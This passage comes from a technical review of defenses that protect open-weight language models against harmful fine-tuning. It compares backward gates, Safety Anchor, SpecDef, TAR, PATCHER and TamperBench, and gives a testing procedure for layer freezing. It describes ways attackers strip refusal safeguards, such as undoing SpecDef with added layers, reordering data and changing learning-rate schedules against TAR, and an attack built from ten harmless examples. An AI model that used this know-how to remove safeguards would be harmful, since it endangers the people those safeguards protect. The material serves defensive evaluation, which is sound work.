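The cancellation fails only when $s$ is exactly zero. The states $(3, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$ then both become $(0, 0)$, so the adapter can't recover the original state. Huang and colleagues avoid this case by also using directions in which the harmful states are very small rather than exactly zero. The restoration then works almost perfectly: on 500 harmless samples, the restored model always gave the highest score to the same token as the original. However, more accurate restoration also lets more of the gradient through.

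The blocking must therefore come from a separate rule, which the paper sets out in an appendix:

$$r(h) = \frac{\lVert hW \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0 & r(h) \le \tau \\ \partial L / \partial h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Huang and colleagues attribute the blocking to the cubic layer and present this "backward gate" as a practical approximation to it. But a developer who uses the gate could leave out both the cubic layer and its inverse and get the same result. The matrix $W$ would then only detect harmful states.

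The gate is an instruction to the training program, much like a freeze, and isn't part of what the model computes when it answers a prompt. Standard training software that computes gradients from the model's forward computation alone would therefore get the full harmful gradient. The protection depends on whatever prevents users from running the released model without the gate.

### How well the gate held, and against what

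The experiments assume the gate stays in place. Huang and colleagues attacked Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B by training the last five layers on about a hundred harmful examples, which fit their limit of one 80-gigabyte GPU. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded and, in the last column, the share of harmless examples whose gradients the gate let through.

| Model and harmful data | Before attack | No defense | Antibody | Backward gate | Harmless examples let through |
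|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, HarmBench | 5% | 29% | 19% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, BeaverTails | 7% | 21.5% | 13.5% | 7% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 4% | 37% | 13% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 3.5% | 78% | 7% | 3.5% | 69% |

With the gate, the success rate is identical before and after the attack in all six rows, but the developer had set the threshold $\tau$ high enough to block every harmful example in a reference set that covered the attacker's training data. For JailbreakBench and HarmBench, the developer built $W$ from the same hundred examples that the attacker trained on. If the gate blocks every training example, the weights barely change, so the model should behave as it did before. The results show that the gate can block data the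 developer already has, but an attacker would normally use other data.

Training on unfamiliar data can also weaken the gate. The gate reads hidden states from the trainable layers below it, so it may stop working once those layers have changed enough. On Qwen3-14B, the team fixed the threshold and continued training on data unlike the reference set. At a low learning rate, the gate still blocked all the harmful reference examples. At four times that rate, it still blocked them all but let through only 59% of harmless examples instead of 79%. At thirty times the low rate, it blocked no harmful examples.

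Adding more harmful examples to the reference set doesn't solve the problem. Each new example adds hidden states that $W$ has to cancel, and eventually no direction is at right angles to all of them. The exact construction ran out of such directions after 13 to 91 examples, depending on the model and dataset. The approximate version worked with more examples. On Qwen3-14B, with the threshold set to block 95% of harmful BeaverTails examples, it let through all harmless examples when $W$ was built from 200 harmful ones, but only a little over 60% when $W$ was built from 500.

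The gate also does not affect anything after it, such as the table that converts final hidden states into token scores. The attacks trained only transformer layers, so they did not test whether training these later components could bypass the gate.

Removing the gate is the most obvious attack, but the threat model excludes it on the grounds that it takes too many resources. Whether it does depends on how the developer packages the model. Since the cubic layer and its inverse cancel out, deleting them along with the gate would leave the model's answers unchanged. Huang and colleagues suggest training a single block to do the work of both the inverse adapter and the next transformer layer, so that cutting out the safeguard would damage the model. They call this a preliminary feasibility check. It also requires a transformer layer after the safeguard, while their main experiments put the safeguard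 after the last one. Anyone who can edit the weights directly can also change a model's behavior without training it or computing gradients.

### Why the output end is attractive

The backward gate sits at the output end of the model, and there is independent evidence that this is a good place for a constraint. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, argue that constraints on inner layers fail because the rest of the network has so many other ways to produce harmful answers. After the last layer, those alternatives run out. The score of each possible next token $t$ is simply

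$$\text{score}(t) = h_{\text{final}} \cdot w_t$$

where $w_t$ is a fixed list of numbers for that token. If the final hidden state for a harmful request stays where it was, the model should still begin with a refusal. No later layer is left to cancel the effect, as there would be after a frozen inner layer.

The method uses a few harmful requests as anchors. Before fine-tuning, the provider records the original model's final hidden state at the end of each request, $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the current state close to it:

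$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $X$ is the set of anchors, eight in the main experiments. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful and the rest from a sentiment classification task. Without a defense, 67.8% of answers to harmful requests were unsafe. The unsafe rate was 76.8% with the penalty applied after the second of the model's 32 layers, 55.9% with it after the thirtieth, and 5.8% with it after the last.

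The defense also worked with more harmful data. When 300 of the 1,000 examples were harmful, the unsafe rate was 7.3%, compared with 74.3% without the penalty. Across four tasks with 10% harmful data, average performance was 78.2% with the penalty and 78.1% without it. Even one randomly chosen anchor reduced the unsafe rate to about 6%. Lu and colleagues explain that the final hidden states of harmful requests cluster together, so holding one in place also holds those near it. These states had an average squared distance of about 2.5 from the anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless requests.

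*Safety Anchor* gives the provider of a fine-tuning service a better place to constrain the model, and its results in that setting are among the strongest for any defense that selects a layer. The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce the penalty, though, because anyone training the downloaded weights can drop it. Locking the output table wouldn't enforce it either, because the penalty acts on the layers that produce the final hidden state.

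### Making all training difficult

For a fully open release, the protection has to survive in the published numbers themselves. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, try to make a model hard to train without changing its answers. Their approach, spectral reparameterization, exploits the curvature of the loss. Where the loss curves sharply, a large training step overshoots, so training has to take smaller steps and needs more of them. Even the fastest method that uses only gradients has a guarantee that weakens as the curvature $L$ grows. To come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss on a convex problem, it needs

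$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_*$ the solution.

The developer raises the curvature by splitting a weight matrix in two. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as $\theta = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, with its singular values in $\Sigma$. The algorithm, SpecDef, multiplies the largest of these by a factor $\alpha$ to get $\tilde\Sigma$, and inserts an extra layer that shrinks the result again:

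$$\theta = \underbrace{\left(U \Sigma \tilde\Sigma^{-1} U^{\top}\right)}_{\text{inserted layer}} \underbrace{\left(U \tilde\Sigma V^{\top}\right)}_{\text{inflated layer}}$$

The product is the original matrix, so the model gives the same answers. A model with a single weight of 2 shows why training becomes harder. If the weight is split into $2000 \times 0.001$, the output for an input of 1 is still 2. Raising the original weight by 0.001 raises the output by 0.001, but raising the small weight by the same amount doubles the output to 4. With a loss of half the squared error, the curvature rises from 1 to about 4 million, and the largest stable step size falls from 2 to about 0.0000005.

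In their language-model experiments, Rosati and colleagues inflated 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers, so the method doesn't require finding the layers responsible for refusal. Scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, even when $\alpha$ was a billion.

One attack was meant to restore knowledge of dangerous biology to a Llama-3.1-8B model from which another method had removed it. Without SpecDef, 20 to 120 training steps raised accuracy above 60% on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on expert knowledge close to weapons development. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, every run at all five learning rates broke down after about ten steps, meaning that the model became at least twice as bad at predicting ordinary text. The researchers count this as a success because the attacker is left with a useless model, although the theory describes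 slow progress rather than collapse. A patient attacker could take smaller steps, but steps below a certain size have no useful effect on the weights.

Setting $\alpha$ too small can speed up an attack. When attacked with harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, the undefended model took 293 steps at the lowest learning rate to pass a harmfulness score of 0.6. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, larger gradients cut this to an average of 33 steps, although at least one of the three runs also damaged the model's language ability. The model collapsed in every run only when $\alpha$ reached a million.

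### What an attacker can undo

Rosati and colleagues describe two serious limits of SpecDef. First, it blocks harmless training as effectively as harmful training, so the public could run the model but not adapt it, and adaptation is one of the main reasons to publish weights. Second, an attacker who recognizes the change can restore the original model by multiplying the inserted layer and the inflated one, since their product is the original matrix.

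The paper proves a general limit that also covers attempts to disguise the split. Under standard assumptions about the network, rewriting a model can raise its curvature without bound only by inflating the weight matrices. If $M$ is the largest singular value in a model with $n$ layers, an attacker can lower it to $M^{1/k}$ by adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers. With $k = 3$, a value of a million falls to 100. However much the developer raises the curvature, the attacker's work grows only with the number of added layers.

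When the researchers inflated a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one extra layer was enough to restore training at $\alpha = 100{,}000$, and three were enough at a billion. They also inflated every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a very small model. Ordinary fine-tuning had removed its safeguard within 10 steps, but undoing the defense first required about four times as many parameters at $\alpha = 100{,}000$ and ten times as many at 10 million. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Those are small obstacles for a 360-million-parameter model, but a tenfold increase in parameters would be expensive for a model with hundreds of billions.

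Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing training can help prevent accidents but can't guarantee security against a capable adversary. They point instead to methods such as hardware checks and encryption, which would again require the developer to keep part of the model out of the user's reach.

### Rehearsing the attack before release

Other defenses adjust the whole model and select no layers. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the best known of them, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then repeats four steps:

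1. Attack a copy of the model with 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
3. Change the original weights in the direction that would have made the attacked copy safer, treating the attack's weight change as a constant.
4. In the same update, penalize any loss of ordinary ability.

The objective combines the last two steps:

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\!\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

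The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. They did better by rewarding high entropy, which makes the attacked copy spread its predictions widely instead of favoring the right answer. This eventually held the attacker back through all 64 steps.

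In the main experiments, the team protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct against relearning dangerous knowledge. They ran 26 attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, with 500 training steps by default. The table shows average WMDP accuracy after the attacks; random guessing would score 25%. The last column shows accuracy on unrelated subjects, without and with TAR.

| Subject | No defense | Best earlier method | TAR | Other subjects |
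|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The protection is substantial, but so is the loss of 8 to 13 points in general knowledge. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% or below, but six raised it above 50%, and the strongest reached 68%, almost the undefended score. An attacker can try several attacks and keep the best result, so the strongest attack is a better guide to security than the average. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was less reliable against methods that train only a few parameters, such as LoRA, and against some learning rates not included in its training.

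TAR did much less to preserve refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary model. A conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Later evaluations found TAR more fragile than these tests suggest.

### When the attacker keeps training

The developer has to choose a defense before release, while the attacker chooses the training budget afterwards. A defense that simulates 64 steps of fine-tuning, or that resists 500, may not resist 3,000. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. It applied six defenses, including Vaccine but not TAR, to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked each with LoRA at three learning rates. Every attack made three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, a total of 3,375 steps.

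In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1 by how useful the answers were to someone making a harmful request, rose by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528. Most of the defenses also did little to delay the increase, which usually happened during the first pass and took about as much training as in the undefended model.

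The one exception was VAA, a defense that trains refusal under disturbed weights and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. It kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness score at or below 0.069 throughout, but the defended model was much less capable, with 42.5% accuracy on general questions at release compared with 66.4% for ordinary Zephyr. On Qwen3-8B, the defended model's harmfulness score peaked at 0.363 at the highest learning rate while accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, so a rising score doesn't always mean that the attacker has obtained a useful model.

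Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once, with one harmful dataset, but the result is hard to attribute to chance because all 72 runs went the same way and the attack required no knowledge of the defenses. They trace the failure to a feature they find in fifteen published methods. Each prepares for a limited attacker, modeled as a small disturbance or a short simulated attack, and nothing maintains the protection once training goes further.

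### Rehearsing longer attacks

The obvious response is to rehearse longer attacks. TAR's design makes this expensive because it simulates new attacks for every update. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a cheaper method, PATCHER. It runs one attack of 300 steps, records the total weight change $\delta$, and reuses it for 1,000 defensive updates before simulating another. Those updates minimize

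$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

so that the model gives safe answers both with and without the attack's changes. Here $\alpha$ is only a weight between the two terms, set to 0.5. The whole procedure took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training.

In the main test, Qwen2.5-1.5B was fully fine-tuned for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards, with the result for ordinary safety training first and the result for PATCHER second.

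| Source of the attacker's harmful data | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% → 18.2% | 38.8% → 18.1% | 58.6% → 26.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% → 37.1% | 29.8% → 18.8% | 66.6% → 47.8% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% → 71.4% | 25.2% → 15.7% | 71.1% → 57.3% |

PATCHER's simulated attacks used examples from BeaverTails, and the defense worked best against attacks that used other examples from the same dataset. When the attack used Toxic-DPO, most AdvBench requests still succeeded. Simulating 50 attack steps gave little protection and 300 gave much more, but going beyond 300 brought smaller gains. The defense weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

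The paper's own theory suggests why longer rehearsals can't settle the matter. The developer wants to follow the gradient that would make the model safest after the real attack, but can only estimate it from the simulated one. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the relative error of that estimate is at most roughly

$$\eta\, M_-\, T_{\text{real}} \;+\; \eta\, G\, M_+\, (T_{\text{real}} - T_{\text{sim}})$$

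$T_{\text{sim}}$ and $T_{\text{real}}$ are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks. $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and $G$ limits the size of the harmful loss's gradient relative to the safe loss's. Lengthening the simulated attack shrinks the second term, which disappears when the two lengths match. The first term grows with $T_{\text{real}}$, which the attacker chooses, no matter how long the simulated attack is. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the defense must fail, but the guarantee weakens for longer attacks, which is where Zloczower and colleagues saw other defenses fail.

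### Leaving the knowledge out

All these methods are meant to stop an attacker from restoring something the model once learned, whereas pretraining data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning it at all. In Deep Ignorance (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the developer removes text about dangerous biology before training the model from scratch. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject instead of undoing a safeguard, which should take more data and more training.

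Rosati and colleagues included a strongly filtered model in their comparison of ten earlier defenses. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it reached only 47.6% on WMDP biology after 510 training steps, while models with the other nine defenses passed or nearly passed 60% within 23 to 70 steps on average. At three times that learning rate, the filtered model also passed 60%, after an average of 126 steps, compared with 20 to 66 for the others. Filtering resisted fine-tuning longest, but a few hundred steps at most is a short delay for someone with suitable data. The comparison is imperfect because the filtered model had a different base model from the others, and its unfiltered version needed a learning rate of at least 0.00001 to learn effectively.

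Filtering also protects something different from refusal. It can keep a model from learning a specialized subject that few legitimate users need, but it can't do much about a request for a phishing email, because a model that has learned to write persuasive business correspondence already has nearly all the skills to write one.

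## How to test a layer-based defense

Many defenses against harmful fine-tuning did well in their first tests but worse when another team tested them. SPPFT preserved most of the models' refusals on mixed data, but three of four models lost nearly all of theirs when Lee and colleagues trained on harmful examples alone. Safe LoRA and Vaccine also looked weaker in later experiments. The original results may still have been correct, since a first test often covers only a few of the attacks a defense will face.

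### Small changes that undid two defenses

Stricter testing began with *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which re-examined two defenses. TAR simulates attacks before release, and Representation Noising makes the hidden states for harmful text resemble noise. Neither defense freezes layers during a customer's training, but mistakes made in testing them can also occur when testing a freeze. The team attacked the exact weights that the developers had published, mostly using the kinds of fine-tuning that the developers claimed their defenses could resist.

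Qi and colleagues first changed only the order of the training examples, which had been the same in all the original tests of Representation Noising. They shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The published scores fell within the range of the new runs, but at two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs produced a model about as harmful as the undefended one.

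TAR had the same problem. It reduced a Llama-3-8B model's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from about 71% to about 25%, the level of random guessing. Its developers reported that two attacks recovered none of the lost accuracy and a third raised accuracy to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated these three attacks, the best of five runs for each exceeded 60%.

Other small changes also mattered:

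- **Training software.** A widely used training library made the attacks more consistent, and Representation Noising then gave no more protection than having no defense.
- **Learning-rate schedule.** With a different schedule, the attack on TAR recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. TAR seems to rely partly on training becoming unstable in the first few steps.
- **Prompt format.** The first published TAR model scored 24% on the standard biology questions but over 45% when the team used a chat format and read the whole answer. A second version fixed this.
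- **Harmless training data.** Training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behavior that Representation Noising was meant to remove, so the information was probably still in the model.

The team also found that 75.3% of the test items for Representation Noising appeared in the data used to train and attack it. A test with that much overlap can't show how a defense handles unfamiliar requests.

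The choice of usefulness tests obscured some of the damage TAR did to the model. In the second version, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 55.0% on MMLU, but from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics. Although TAR was a safeguard against one kind of harm, it also weakened ordinary refusal. The model complied with 18.8% of the requests in a general set of harmful prompts, up from 4.3% before TAR.

Averages can hide failures too. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined averaged its results over 28 attacks. Only two used LoRA, and both largely succeeded.

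The effect of random seeds is easy to calculate. If an attack succeeds in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attack has a probability $p = 0.3$ of succeeding on each run, a tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing the defense hold, while an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of breaking it. Several failed attacks are therefore weak evidence of safety. At 95% confidence, three failures in a row rule out only success rates above 63%, and ten rule out only those above 26%.

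### Searching for the strongest attack

A year later, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of retesting into a standard benchmark. It grew out of SafeTuneBed and covers 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defenses added by other researchers.

The benchmark has nine attacks. Two train the model on harmless text to simulate accidental damage. Six train it on harmful examples, one in French and three with wording borrowed from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. The ninth changes the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of its weights.

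For each model and each of the eight training attacks, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, using earlier results to choose later combinations. It varied the learning rate and its schedule, the length of training, the prompt format and, under LoRA, the size of the adapter. The ninth attack required too much compute to search, so it used fixed settings.

A harmfulness score from 0 to 1 measured whether the answers complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing they were. Accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, measured usefulness. If $H(c)$ is the harmfulness and $U(c)$ the accuracy after an attack with settings $c$, and $U_0$ is the accuracy before it, the reported result is

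$$\max_c H(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(c) \ge 0.9\,U_0$$

Without this limit, the search could select an attack that ruins the model. For one attack on Qwen3-8B, the setting that appeared most harmful cut the model's accuracy from 59% to 18%, which would leave it of little use to an attacker. Hossain and colleagues searched only for high harmfulness and applied the limit afterwards. They might have found stronger attacks if they had included usefulness in the search from the start.

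Every model had a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller experiments, two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B, reached 0.88 and 0.93, so size alone did not protect them.

Of the five published defenses, TAR and CRL held up best. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. The usefulness limit doesn't account for this loss because it compares each model's usefulness just before and after the attack. CRL trains a model to group its hidden states for harmful prompts together. It reduced average harmfulness after harmless training from 0.35 to 0.26 and kept the model useful, but it made almost no difference against malicious attacks.

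Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defenses, including two that target only part of a model. Targeted Vaccine, which selects layers, left two Llama models with less than 10% accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and their average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. With RSN-Tune, which trains the safety neurons found by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, harmfulness on two models was within 0.04 of the undefended score. However, RSN-Tune was designed for harmless fine-tuning, and Hossain and colleagues could not reproduce its benefit even with the original code.

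A defense that fails against a strong attack can still be useful against a smaller one. Booster trains a model so that one step of harmful fine-tuning has little effect. With settings tuned against an attack of at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, Booster reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR brought harmfulness below 0.82 on any model.

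TamperBench doesn't test layer freezing, because its attackers have the model's weights and could train the frozen layers anyway. A fine-tuning service can still use TamperBench's search over attack settings, limited to the settings its customers can change.

### Five checks

Lee and colleagues propose five checks for any defense based on a claim about where safety is located. Each check comes from a failure in their own experiments.

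| Check | Error it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the attacker about the defense | Mistaking an attacker's ignorance for protection | Freezing and removal of the top two directions both ended at 0% refusal |
| Report a range of doses | Assuming that success at one dose carries over to others | The Llama freeze worked with five harmful examples and failed with a hundred |
| Score harmless prompts | Counting a model that refuses too much as safe | A repair restored refusal but also blocked harmless requests |
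| Beat a matched control | Crediting the location when any change of that size would work | Shrinking the update worked as well as projecting it under adaptive attacks |
| Give the defender something observable | Relying on a defense that can fail unnoticed | The detector flagged 3 of 14 failed repairs |

Lee and colleagues added the original refusal direction back into the hidden states of an attacked Qwen model. The model then refused 98% of harmful prompts, close to the original model's 99%, but it also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, while the original had refused none. Testing only on harmful prompts would have missed this over-refusal.

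The five checks don't require a search over training settings, and Lee and colleagues didn't do one for their freezes. They trained each LoRA freeze with one learning rate and three passes over the data. Other settings might have broken the freeze at five examples, which weakens their evidence that freezing works there. Their evidence that it fails at a hundred examples is hardly affected, because one successful attack is enough to show a failure.

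### The procedure

A provider can combine these lessons in seven steps:

1. State who chooses the data, who runs the training and who keeps the weights. If the attacker runs the training, a freeze offers no protection and the test can stop here.
2. Fix the attacker's budget, including the number of harmful examples, the total size of the dataset, the number of passes and the number of attempts. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of a safe: TL-15 means that it withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can open it.
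3. Tell the attacker exactly what the defense does, and search over every setting a customer can change.
4. Run matched controls.
5. Increase the dose until the defense fails, and repeat every dose with several random seeds. Keep the test prompts out of the data used for the attack and for building the defense.
6. Score refusal, unsafe answers, refusal of harmless prompts and performance on the customer's task separately.
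7. Report the worst run, the dose at which the defense fails and any sign by which the provider could notice the failure.

### A test record for Llama-3.1-8B

Suppose a fine-tuning service is considering freezing layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B. The numbers in its record come from Lee and colleagues. The ranges cover three random seeds, and "control" means freezing layers 14 to 31 instead.

| Field | Entry |
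|---|---|
| Who controls the training | The provider; the customer supplies the data |
| Defense | No LoRA adapters on layers 0–17 of 32 |
| Largest attack tested | 100 harmful examples, three passes |
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows which layers are frozen |
| Refusal before fine-tuning | 92–96% |
| Refusal, 5 harmful examples alone | 91–96% (control 16–24%) |
| Refusal, 5 harmful among 100 | 74–92% (control 2–6%) |
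| Refusal, 15 harmful among 100 | 8–14% (control 0–2%) |
| Refusal, 100 harmful examples alone | 0–1% (control 0%) |
| Unsafe rate, 5 harmful among 100 | 8–16% (control 80–90%; before fine-tuning 4–5%) |
| Unsafe rate, 100 harmful examples alone | 89–92% (control 96–97%) |
| Harmless prompts refused, 5 harmful among 100 | 0% (before fine-tuning 6%) |
| Task loss, 5 harmful among 100 (lower is better) | 1.52–1.56 (no freeze 1.44–1.53; before fine-tuning 1.94) |
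| Where it fails | Between 10 and 25 harmful examples alone; between 5 and 15 among 100 |
| Accuracy on a customer's task | **No published number** |
| Datasets of more than 100 examples | **No published number** |
| Other learning rates or more passes | **No published number** |
| A second source of harmful data | **No published number** |
| Data designed to get around the freeze | **No published number** |
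| How often a warning would catch a failed freeze | **No published number** |

The freeze is worth using as a second safeguard against accidental contamination, after data screening, once it has passed a test on datasets of realistic size. With five harmful examples, it prevented most of the damage and raised task loss only slightly. If a customer's file contained 20 harmful examples, screening would have to remove 15 of them to get down to the five at which the freeze is known to work.

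The provider can't assume that ordinary data will dilute the harmful examples. In their survey, Li and colleagues trained two smaller models on 5,000 examples, of which 250 were harmful. After ordinary LoRA training, the refusal rates were only 4% and 6%. SaLoRA, a defense that keeps the update away from directions linked to safety, raised them to only 16% and 12%. Neither experiment tested layer freezing, but both show that harmful examples can do serious damage even when they make up only 5% of a large dataset. The provider should therefore also test every finished model on harmful prompts before making it available.

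A provider should not rely on the freeze to stop a malicious customer, because such a customer can upload 25 harmful examples instead of five, and the freeze has already failed at 25. Most of the missing tests involve stronger attacks, so running them is unlikely to change this recommendation.

Screening can't reliably keep the dose low either, because an attack may not need any harmful examples. Li and colleagues tested an attack that used only ten harmless question-and-answer pairs. It reduced refusal from 74% to 6% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 100% to 22% on Qwen3-4B. Nobody has published a test of the freeze against this attack.
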